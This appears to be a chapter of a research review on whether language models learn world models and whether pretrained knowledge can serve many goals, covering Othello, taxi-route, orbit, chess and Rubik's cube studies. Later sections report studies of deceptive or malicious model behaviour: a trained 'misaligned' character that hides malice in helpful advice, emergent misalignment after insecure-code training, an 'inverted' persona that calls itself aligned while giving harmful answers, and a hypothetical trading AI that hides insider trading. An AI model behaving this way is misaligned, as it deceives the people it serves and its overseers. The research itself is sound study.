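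In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% for the next move. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. For models trained on about 140,000 real games, the two-move error rate was between about 22% and 37%. Models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than models trained from scratch, so general knowledge of language was little help with the rules of this game.

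### Places and dates

Othello-GPT was trained only on game records, but Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied models trained on ordinary text. They gave Llama 2 base models tens of thousands of news headlines and names of places, historical figures and works of art, recorded the activations on the last token of each, and trained linear probes on those activations to predict latitude and longitude or a date. The models had no post-training, so any information the probes recovered came from next-token prediction, as step 1 requires.

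For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world and 84% of the variation in historical figures' dates of death. For places in New York City, such as schools and minor bridges, the figure was 36%. People write far less about those places, so we would expect the lower figure if what a model learns depends on how often it appears in text.

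The probe itself might have supplied some of the map. If a model represented only which country each place is in, a probe trained on labelled places could learn where the countries are and put every town at its country's centre, which would look like a fairly good map. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so guessing would score 0.5. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, still far better than guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which suggests that the model had its own rough layout and the probe had learned to convert it to latitude and longitude.

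Later work has found the same information with other methods. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used a probe that can follow curves and surfaces in the activations, and recovered dates and American places from the smallest Llama 2 model. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found both kinds of information in current embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers.

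Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where such maps come from. Let $P_i$ be how often word $i$ occurs and $P_{ij}$ how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. For months, years and places, they found that

$$P_{ij} \approx P_i\,P_j\,C(d_{ij}),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two in time or space. The product $P_iP_j$ is how often the words would meet by chance, and $C$ adjusts it by an amount that depends only on the distance. They proved that a simple model trained on nothing but these pair counts must then arrange the words in waves. For month number $t$, the two largest components are proportional to

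$$\cos\frac{2\pi t}{12} \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi t}{12},$$

which puts the months on a circle with January opposite July. Large language models have the same circle. It survived even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season. "Snow" and "harvest", for instance, would each appear more often with some months than with others.

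Even a simple table of word pairs can produce a readable map, although it can't be used to predict what would happen if a bridge closed. Some of the literature calls this kind of map a "world model". *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) expressly limits the term to a fixed arrangement that a linear probe can recover, and leaves out change over time and causes. The map is real knowledge, and it would help a tourist as much as a general. But decisions depend on what happens next, so a model that supports them must also represent how the world changes.

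### Routes through Manhattan

A model can predict legal next steps almost perfectly while representing nothing. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, hardly any position has a full column, so a model that picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

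"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" introduces stricter tests for worlds that form a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite list of states with a rule that gives the next state for each possible token. In a street map, the state is the current junction plus the destination, and the tokens are turns. The paper proves that a model with exactly the right set of legal next tokens after every sequence also has the right set of legal continuations, and so has recovered the whole automaton. This guarantee doesn't extend to a model that is only nearly right. In Connect Four, two different positions may allow the same moves for a long time, so a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly while recovering little of the automaton.

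The first test, compression, uses two sequences that lead to the same state. A correct model should allow the same continuations after both. The second test, distinction, uses sequences that lead to different states and measures how well the model identifies continuations that are legal in one state but not the other.

The researchers took the start and end points of 12.6 million taxi rides in Manhattan and generated directions between them on a map of 4,580 junctions. They trained separate models on the shortest routes, on "noisy" shortest routes (with street lengths altered at random to imitate traffic), and on random walks. They had each model give directions for journeys it hadn't seen. In some trials they added detours by replacing 10% of the model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

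| Training routes | Probe finds the current junction | Passes compression test | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 19% | 99% | 9% |
| Noisy shortest | 90% | 7% | 96% | 4% |
| Random walks | 99% | 68% | 99% | 100% |

All three models predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys, but it usually failed when forced to make a few turns it hadn't chosen. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Correct directions with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map.

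The compression scores depend partly on a threshold, because the researchers counted a turn as allowed only if the model gave it a probability of at least 1%. A model trained on efficient routes may give a legal but wasteful turn a lower probability than that. The detour results don't have this problem, since the model only had to continue from wherever it was.

All three models trained on the same next-token loss with no task reward, so the differences came mainly from the data. The random-walk model had more training text, but the noisy-route model was just as large and failed despite training on 1.7 billion tokens. Efficient drivers visit only the places on their way, so their routes contain little information about what to do anywhere else. A model's knowledge can therefore be specific to one task, even with no reward in the loss, if the people who produced the data were all pursuing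 that task. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on championship games failed both tests and one trained on random games did well. Ordinary text comes from people with many different purposes, which should make it more like random walks than taxi routes, although most people writing about any narrow subject may share the same purpose.

### How well models keep track of states

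Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 accepted the same further statements after both sets only 21% of the time. The other models' scores ranged from 8% to 53%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are better evidence of the gap between solving a puzzle and tracking its state than of what models can do now.

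Smaller models have trouble tracking much simpler situations. *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Raman and colleagues, 2025) tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on made-up automata, objects moved between boxes, and fruit passed between people. On the automata, accuracy was perfect with few states and many example transitions, but fell as the number of states grew. Interventions showed that the models often failed to carry information about the latest action to the point where they predicted the next state. The models seemed to be matching patterns in earlier examples.

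Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used a harsher test in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 models, each with 86 million parameters, on chess games and had an adversary play white against them. The adversary always chose the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply, and it won if the model ever made an illegal move. Each model played from 1,000 opening positions.

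The models trained on the largest collections of games made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. Yet the adversary won from 97% of the positions against the next-token model trained on ten million random games. The next-token model trained on 16 million human games lost from only about 39%, but this rose to 86% when play began after 60 random moves instead of a familiar opening. Some models also became very unreliable soon after move 150, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules of chess don't change at that point.

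Balogh and Jelasity then asked whether the board that a probe can read affects the moves. They compared two gradients at the model's final layer, the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the probe's error about the board and the direction that would most increase the error in the predicted move. If the move depended on the same features as the readable board, the two directions should overlap. The average cosine distance, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles, was between 0.966 and 1.000 for every model.

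In the next-token models trained on random games, an adversary that tried to make the probe's board as wrong as possible caused fewer illegal moves than a random adversary did. When it caused an illegal move in the model trained on human games, the move was also illegal on the probe's board about 80% of the time. In those cases, the model made the illegal move even though the correct information was available in its activations.

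Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the readable board plays no causal part in the prediction. Their gradients don't prove this, because they come only from the final layer. The model may already have used the board to choose its move by then, and the probe could be reading information the model no longer needs. The successful edits to Othello-GPT began halfway through the network. But the result does show that a board a probe can read at the end of the computation needn't be guiding the move. They also show that training the model to make the board readable doesn't make it follow the rules much better.

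### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately, and Isaac Newton later found the law of gravitation that explains them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, such as calculating the force on a planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a next-token predictor makes the same advance from describing orbits to finding the law.

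Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of positions. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in solar systems it hadn't seen. To find out what the model had learned, they trained copies of it further on 100 small datasets, one copy per dataset. Each dataset had 100 examples of a simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities. If the model represented these quantities, a copy should need only a few examples to learn such a function, and should give similar answers for systems in similar states. Instead, the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

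Next they trained the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They used a program that searches for a short formula to fit the model's answers. On five different samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance at all. When the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

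Part of the test was unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, and a model could predict orbits perfectly without representing it. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the further training, which left only the distance to account for within a system. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The search then found $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which at least makes the force weaker with distance but is still wrong. A formula search can turn small errors into a strange expression, so the exact formulas matter less than the failure to settle on one law.

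In a smaller version of the test, three leading language models of early 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received a planet's positions with ten of the 450 forces filled in and had to supply the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The models could certainly have stated Newton's law, but they failed to apply it when the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces.

The same researchers returned to Othello to test which differences between boards their models had kept. They gave boards arbitrary yes-or-no labels, trained the models on 100 labeled examples, and checked how the models labeled new positions. For all five network designs, the pretrained models were worse at telling different boards apart than networks with no pretraining. They were especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal next moves. When a pretrained model had to write out the board,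 it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This is close to value equivalence, with next-token prediction in place of the reward, because the model keeps the differences that matter for the next token and tends to lose others.

The incomplete board still helped the transformer with tasks it had not been pretrained for. After further training to identify which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without pretraining. It also did better at comparing the two halves of the board and at counting discs along the edges.

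### Modelling people or modelling the world

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects the idea that language models have world models. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that imitating what people say is different from modelling the world, because the people have the model. He said language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say", but not what will happen. However, in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a conversation published by Sequoia Capital, he put them at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

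Sutton was answering Patel, who had just suggested that a model would have to build a world model to imitate trillions of tokens of text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the same case in a 2023 interview quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*. He argued that the statistics of text come from the world that produced it, so predicting text well means understanding that world. For example, representing what lorries do on ice helps a model predict the next words of a report that begins "The driver braked hard on the ice, and the lorry".

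The two sides make different predictions only where what people write differs from what happens. In action films, a man who is shot flies backwards across the room, but a real bullet is far too light to throw him. A good text predictor should continue a thriller with the flying body and a forensic report with a man who drops where he stood. It needs to represent how writers describe shootings as well as what bullets do, and the kind of document it seems to be continuing determines which of these shapes its answer. If everyone who writes about a subject is mistaken, a model lowers its next-token loss by repeating the mistake.

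Most of the experiments above don't test this directly. Othello games, taxi directions and simulated orbits are records of events, with no human author who might be wrong. The experiments do show that Sutton's objection can't apply to next-token prediction as such. Othello-GPT works out what the board becomes after each move, which is a prediction of what happens in its small world, and the edits show that it uses the result. The experiments also show that Sutskever's argument depends heavily on the word "well". Perfect prediction would require the right automaton, but the taxi and orbit models predicted almost perfectly without learning the street map or the law of gravity.

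Ordinary text has an advantage over those records because it contains explanations. The orbit model had to infer gravitation from positions alone, while a language model can learn Newton's law from thousands of textbooks. Sutton could answer that a model may repeat the law without using it, as the three language models did with the unlabelled forces. To find out whether a model uses such laws or only repeats them, researchers would need to test base models on outcomes that people regularly get wrong or never write down, and compare the answers with the facts and the common belief.

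On current evidence, Sutton is wrong that text predictors have no model of the world, but right that they can predict what people write without being able to predict what happens. For step 3, this means that a base model's knowledge isn't specific to one goal, but is most reliable in situations like those in its training text. An unusual goal is likely to lead an agent into less familiar situations, much as a detour took the taxi models off their usual routes.

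## Whether one pretrained model can serve many goals

A base model can write for people who want opposite things. It will argue that the defendant broke into the house if the prompt is the start of a prosecutor's closing speech, and that he was at his sister's all evening if the prompt is the start of the defence's. Both speeches use the same knowledge of burglary, courts and juries. This is the simplest evidence for step 4, the claim that a base model's knowledge can be combined with many goals. But the model only has to sound like a lawyer for a page or two, which is less than a developer needs from a model meant to pursue one goal across thousands of tasks.

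### The simulator argument

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a network trained only to predict text is a simulator, a general rule for how text continues, and that the characters it writes are simulacra. A simulacrum can have goals, but the simulator applies the same rule whether or not the character achieves them, just as the laws of physics apply equally to a burglar and the policeman chasing him. It will continue a story in which the burglar is caught as readily as one in which he escapes.

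Janus derived the "prediction orthogonality thesis" from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and the premise that agents are predictable in principle. According to janus's thesis, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, at any skill level up to the limit of the model's own power. If an agent with some strange goal could exist, a good enough predictor could work out its next move. A model too weak to predict a grandmaster's moves can't simulate one, but a model that can predict them can also predict a beginner's.

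Several features of pretraining suggest that the network wouldn't acquire a goal of its own. The people who wrote the training text had conflicting aims and often pursued them badly, so no single goal explains the text well. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, have little to do with anyone's aims, and predicting them takes only knowledge of the world. The network's predictions also don't change the document during pretraining, so training doesn't reward it for steering the text towards something easier to predict.

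The argument holds only if the network is "inner-aligned", meaning that it does what the loss rewards and has no separate aim. A low loss can't confirm this, because a network that predicted text equally well for some purpose of its own would have the same loss.

Even if the condition holds, the thesis doesn't guarantee that a real model's knowledge is available to every goal. To continue an engineer's notes with a sound bridge design, the model must be able to design a bridge. It must also treat the notes as a good engineer's work, because next-token training rewards realistic text, and realistic notes may contain mistakes. For this reason, janus warned that prompt-based tests can underestimate a model, since a better prompt might always bring out a better answer.

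### Predictors that have no goals of their own

The pseudonymous writer porby later argued in *FAQ* that predictors of this kind would be a relatively safe foundation for building agents. Porby calls a system "goal agnostic" if it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world and a random sample of its behaviour is extremely unlikely to be that of a dangerous agent that resists correction.

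The second condition is necessary because a system can have no unconditional preferences and still be dangerous. For example, a machine might do nothing when its switch is to the left and try to bring about the worst possible outcome when the switch is to the right. It has no unconditional preferences, since everything depends on the switch. A language model's prompt is like a switch with an enormous number of positions. According to porby, hardly any of them produce a dangerous agent, and ordinary prompts lead to ordinary behaviour.

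A goal-agnostic system can still play chess to win. If someone prompted a broad predictor with the record of a game between two very strong players, it would continue with very strong moves. A different machine might search all possible actions for the one that makes defeat least likely. Both would beat a human, but the searching machine might also do terrible things to avoid losing, while the predictor imitates a chess player, and chess players care about things besides chess.

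The example supports only a weaker form of step 4. Prompting gives a model a goal as a person would hold it, along with the other concerns and limits that person would probably have. It doesn't easily produce an agent that cares about only one thing.

In the comments on *FAQ*, one reader objected that a trading company might want an AI system to maximise its profits without human involvement. If the system hid its insider trading well enough, the harm would fall on other people and the company would have little reason to stop. porby expected early, visible failures to frighten careless companies into taking more care, but said that this was no guarantee. Another reader pointed out that a system with no goals has no reason to check its work for disastrous side effects, so it could be brilliant at inventing new technology but only slightly better than people at being careful.

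Porby estimated a roughly 30% chance of catastrophe and attributed 75–80% of that risk to misuse. These objections are reasons to doubt that goal-agnostic systems are safe, but they don't count against step 4. Anyone who fears misuse is assuming that people could easily apply a predictor's knowledge to harmful goals.

### Whether better prediction helps with a later goal

If later goals can use what a model learned from prediction, better predictors should make better agents once developers add a goal. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles, with examples that worked through several possible lines of play before giving the answer. Finally, they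 used RL on more puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise. They studied 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

Models that predicted human games better also solved more puzzles after RL. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if the rankings matched perfectly, had a strength of 0.93 with the least RL and 0.99 with the most. The loss on human games was a better guide to a model's score after extensive RL than to its score just before RL began. The researchers summarised the results with a formula:

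$$\text{score} = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_0\big).$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $C$ is the amount of compute used for RL. The function $f$ gives the expected score at a fixed reference amount of RL compute, $C_0$, and $g$ is the improvement from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Lower loss raised $f$, and more pretraining data raised $g$, so models with more pretraining tended to reach higher scores and improve faster. The formula applies only while scores are still rising, because they can't rise further once a model solves every puzzle.

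The score in the formula is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. RL raised it for every size of model tested. The researchers also measured pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. In the smallest model tested with RL, which had 20 million parameters, pass@16 rose sharply at first and then more slowly. In larger models it stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly, and spending the same computing on more pretraining often raised it more. For the larger models, then, RL mainly made success more reliable on puzzles they could already solve in 16 attempts. (*What reinforcement learning changes inside the network* examines how much of RL's apparent benefit was already present in base models.)

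On hard puzzles, RL also sometimes promoted correct moves whose probability had been below 5%, but it strengthened some of the models' wrong choices too.

Shen and colleagues then asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share that gave the best pass@1 rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. When compute was limited, the model was still too weak to benefit from starting RL early. As compute increased, further pretraining brought smaller gains and RL became the better use of the additional compute.

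The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly from a collection of mathematical text. The researchers saved 14 versions at different points in pretraining, then fine-tuned each one and trained it with RL on mathematical problems. Versions with lower pretraining loss improved faster during RL and scored higher after it.

These results are strong evidence that prediction can prepare a model for a later goal, but the training data came from people who were already pursuing that goal. Chess players are trying to win, and the solution to a chess puzzle is the move that a very strong player would choose. Much mathematical text is written by people trying to get the right answer. A harder test would train the same chess models for a variant in which players win by losing all their pieces. Knowing how a bishop moves would still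 help, but habits such as protecting the queen would make the models play worse.

### Learning a cube from random turns

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on Rubik's Cube data that wasn't directed at any goal. They gave the models a scrambled cube and a series of random turns, and trained them to predict the colour of every square after each turn. They then fine-tuned the models on the shortest solutions and used RL with a reward for solving the cube.

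They made 41 versions for each of two cubes, a small one with two squares along each edge and the ordinary one with three. The versions differed only in how much they had trained on random turns. Before RL, the researchers measured how accurately a linear probe could read the cube's colours from each model's activations. They then compared this accuracy with the improvement from RL:

| Cube | Correlation, all 41 versions | Correlation, without the weakest |
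|---|---|---|
| Small (2×2×2) | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary (3×3×3) | 0.35 | 0.84 |

Gupta and colleagues left out the weakest versions for a different reason on each cube. On the small cube, those models solved too few puzzles for RL to reward. On the ordinary cube, they solved only a small share of easy scrambles, and their gains were large because they started so low. Both reasons are plausible, but because they differ between cubes, the higher correlations without those models deserve some caution. The final results on the ordinary cube are clearer, with a correlation of 0.98 between probe accuracy and the share of cubes that a model could solve after RL.

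The models also used the information the probe could read to choose their moves. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different cube, the next move often suited the new cube, and this happened more often in models trained to predict the colours.

Learning general knowledge still took data away from fine-tuning. When state prediction and fine-tuning shared a fixed amount of data, the best results after long training came from using only about an eighth of it for state prediction. Beyond that, another example of a solved cube helped more than another series of random turns. This is a small, measured case of the trade-off described in *Orthogonality is expensive*, where knowledge that could serve other goals uses up resources that could serve the current one.

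The random turns make this a better test of goal-free data than chess, but the training differed from ordinary text prediction. Researchers supplied the correct colour of every square after every turn, whereas most writers leave out nearly everything about the situation they describe. The chess models learned by ordinary next-token prediction, but from the games of players with a goal. Neither study cleanly tests whether predicting text without a shared goal prepares a model for any later goal.

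### How a reward can bring out unused knowledge

A model may learn a method from its training text but seldom use it until it is trained with a reward that favors the method. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* by training models to multiply 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples showed the calculation one number at a time before the answer, and the rest showed only the answer.

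The models learned the long method easily, but they couldn't learn to give the answer directly. After about ten million examples, their most likely response was still a short guess, which was right about half the time.

We can work out why the model didn't use the method it knew. Suppose the first number is 1. A long calculation begins by writing 1, while a short guess is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. So the most likely first token is 1, with a probability of 0.25 from long calculations and $0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.375$ from short guesses. After writing it, the model is more likely to stop than to carry on, because 0.375 is larger than 0.25. In general, the model carries on only if the share of long examples, $p$, satisfies

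$$p > \frac{1-p}{2}, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{1}{3}.$$

The experiments showed a threshold at about the same place.

If a developer samples many answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them, the ratio of long to short answers doubles from 1:3 to 2:3, because long calculations are always correct and short guesses are correct half the time. Long answers now make up 40% of the total, above one-third, so the full calculation becomes the model's most likely response. In the experiments, RL raised accuracy from chance to 100% with a tiny fraction of the number of examples used in pretraining, but it sometimes failed when it started before the model had learned enough from prediction.

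The reward could work so quickly because the method was already in the training data, an assumption Tsilivis and colleagues make explicitly. It seems reasonable for mathematics, because many people have written out correct solutions, but it is less reasonable for a goal that no writer has pursued.

### Training one model to be kind or malicious

Each experiment so far has added a single goal. A more direct test of step 4 would train copies of one model towards opposed goals. The closest available experiments train models to have different characters. They start from instruction-tuned models, which have already had some post-training, so they don't test base models directly.

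In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave 11 characters to each of three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One character, "flourishing", puts the good of humanity above everything else. Another, "misaligned", hides malice in apparently helpful advice. For each character, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, and a larger model answered questions in that character. They trained the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in its new character, and they trained it on those too.

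To find out what the training had changed, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice. A separate model judged which trait it had shown. Training on the same character made the three models' preferences more similar, raising their average rank correlation from 0.44 to 0.87. The training had little or no effect on common tests of general ability.

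Fine-tuning on this scale can therefore give a model one of several different characters without much loss of knowledge, at least by those tests. But the training mostly changed the style of the answers. When asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all refused, each in its own style. A character isn't quite the same as a goal, and a model that sounds malicious may not be good at carrying out a malicious plan.

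Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic explain such results in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) with a later version of the simulator argument. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite evidence that post-trained models reuse internal features from pretraining. For example, one direction in the activations separates the Assistant from other characters. Researchers found the same direction in base models, where it represented helpful, professional people. This evidence could be one-sided, because features left over from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones.

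If this account is right, a developer can't always choose a model's traits separately. Researchers found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) produced the effect with other training data and with RL, and found an internal "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled it. The same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, as Marks and colleagues point out. Someone who secretly plants flaws in other people's code is more likely than most to wish them harm, and the model had learned this from text. When the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious, because following the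 request didn't suggest a malicious character.

Choosing a character can also change which facts a model uses. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It then said there were 38 American states, as though it were the nineteenth century. The model presumably still had the modern number in its weights, but the character it was simulating wouldn't have known it.

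This makes tests of general ability hard to interpret. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on answers written by an "evil" character. The models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, hardly changed. Other copies, trained on incorrect advice from data that Wang and colleagues had used, did worse across subjects. Su and colleagues treat the drop as a loss of capability, but a model that has learned to play someone who gives wrong answers might do badly on a test while still having the right answers stored.

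In the same experiments, the models trained on incorrect advice showed almost no malice, although similar training had produced emergent misalignment in other work. Su and colleagues defined malice strictly, counting only clear intent to harm or control people and support for illegal or plainly unethical acts. Their models were also small. Whether narrow training changes a model's whole character probably depends on the model and on how researchers measure the change.

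The new character may also be incoherent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) tested copies of a 32-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on one of six harmful datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Researchers asked each copy 150 times whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. Some copies gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others had an "inverted" persona, giving harmful answers but describing themselves as aligned.

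Training for one character could also make a model worse at simulating others. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages the mechanisms a model uses to create characters and keep them distinct. In its experiments, the fine-tuned models' answers varied more when they were asked the same question repeatedly in the same role. If the effect is general, a base model could serve many goals, but training it for one would make it less able to serve the rest. A developer who kept a copy of the base model could still start again from that copy.

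### From shared knowledge to separable goals

The same body of knowledge can evidently support both a kind assistant and a malicious one. These experiments do not confirm the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis covers almost any goal and they tested only a few that people often write about. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis also requires that an unusual goal add no difficulty beyond the difficulty of achieving it. None of these studies compared how much training it takes to instil an unusual goal with how much it takes to instil a familiar one.

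The knowledge in a base model may be available to many goals, but there is reason to expect that the text that supplied it also makes some goals easier to instil than others. RL can only reinforce behaviour that a model sometimes produces, as Clay and colleagues found with their film quotation, and a base model produces familiar behaviour much more often than strange behaviour. Changing the pretraining text can change which behaviour is familiar. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better.

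A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* expected a model's training to affect which goals are easiest to train into it next. A model trained for conversation might be easy to train for friendly chat and hard to train to seek power, while the reverse might be true of a model trained to win long strategic games. This is a guess, but it fits the idea that each stage of training makes some later goals easier to train than others.

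Some goals may also last better than others. Wang and colleagues found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour in a model with emergent misalignment. Harmful goals may be fragile, or the model may have been returning to a character that much more training had established earlier. To tell which, researchers would have to train copies of one base model equally long towards opposed goals, then measure how much further training it took to reverse each one.

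A different mistake is to treat a possible goal as a likely one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that discussions of AI risk often slip from the claim that an intelligent system could have harmful goals to the claim that it probably will. The fact that the same knowledge can serve many goals doesn't justify that step. If a base model's knowledge could serve a poisoner's goals as well as a doctor's, the chance that the model ends up with a poisoner's goals depends on what its developers, or anyone who steals it, do with it and on how training generalises.

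Even if different goals draw on the same knowledge, skills learned later may not transfer as easily. For example, a chess model can learn how the pieces move through prediction, then learn through RL to look for a forced win. If its goal changes to saving a draw from a losing position, it still needs the rules, but its habit of looking for a win could lead it to overlook the best defence. Letcher and colleagues showed that agents trained only on rewards can store enough information about their surroundings to support new goals, but the agents needed a separate algorithm to extract it. A language model with extensive RL might therefore transfer its pretraining knowledge easily to a new goal but have to relearn how to use it.

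## What a model keeps in view while carrying out a task

To choose its next action, a language model may need only some of the facts relevant to a task, as long as it can recover the others later. If researchers probe the model as it chooses an action and don't find a fact, the network may have lost that fact or may still hold it somewhere else. The model could use the fact for a later goal only if the network still holds it.

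### Three levels of state abstraction

A state abstraction treats different states of the world as the same when their differences don't matter for a stated purpose. Suppose Box A contains a key and a coin, Box B contains a letter and Box C is empty. The counts 2, 1 and 0 are enough to say how many objects are in each box, but not to find the key, or even to predict the counts after someone moves it. Moving the key to Box C changes the counts to 1, 1 and 1. If the key and the letter had started in each other's places, the counts would have been the same at first, but moving the key to Box C would have changed them to 2, 0 and 1.

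Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, trace the usual levels of abstraction to a classification from 2006, which sorts them by what they preserve. Let $\phi(s)$ be the abstract state that includes the state $s$. An abstraction preserves the world's dynamics if, whenever $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, every action $a$ brings the same reward in both states and leads to each abstract state $x$ with the same probability:

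$$r(s_1,a) = r(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in x} p(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in x} p(s' \mid s_2,a).$$

The counts fail this condition, as the key shows. A coarser abstraction preserves only the value of each action, so that $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ and then acting as well as possible. The coarsest preserves only the best action, $\pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2)$. An agent with this last abstraction could do its task perfectly, but it couldn't predict what would happen next or tell a slightly wasteful action from a disastrous one. (Value equivalence applies a similar idea to whole models of the world.)

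Even an abstraction that preserves the dynamics can leave out information that a later task needs. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a lock with three dials, each with five positions. The agent earns a reward when the left and middle dials both show four, and the right dial only ever changes at random. The lock has 125 states, but an agent can ignore the right dial and treat them as 25. If it later had to open a lock that depended on the right dial, those 25 states would not be enough, because they don't include that dial's position.

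Many tasks require an agent to keep surprisingly little of its history in view. Chittepu and colleagues studied language-model agents that normally reread everything they have seen and done, and searched for short programs to replace this history with a compact summary. In text simulations of household tasks and simple science experiments, the summaries cut the agents' input by up to 71% and 57%, respectively. Average success changed by +1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3. These results measure what the tasks require, and a model given the full history might still represent much more.

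### The container task

*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) tests what models represent using a task in which each level of abstraction requires different facts. A language model directs an agent that moves along a row of containers, picking up objects and putting them down until everything matches a target arrangement. In one example, the row is Bucket A, Basket A, Basket B, Crate A and Basket C. The agent is at Basket A, which contains a letter. It has to pick up the letter, fetch a key from Bucket A, and move a beer from Basket B to Crate A.

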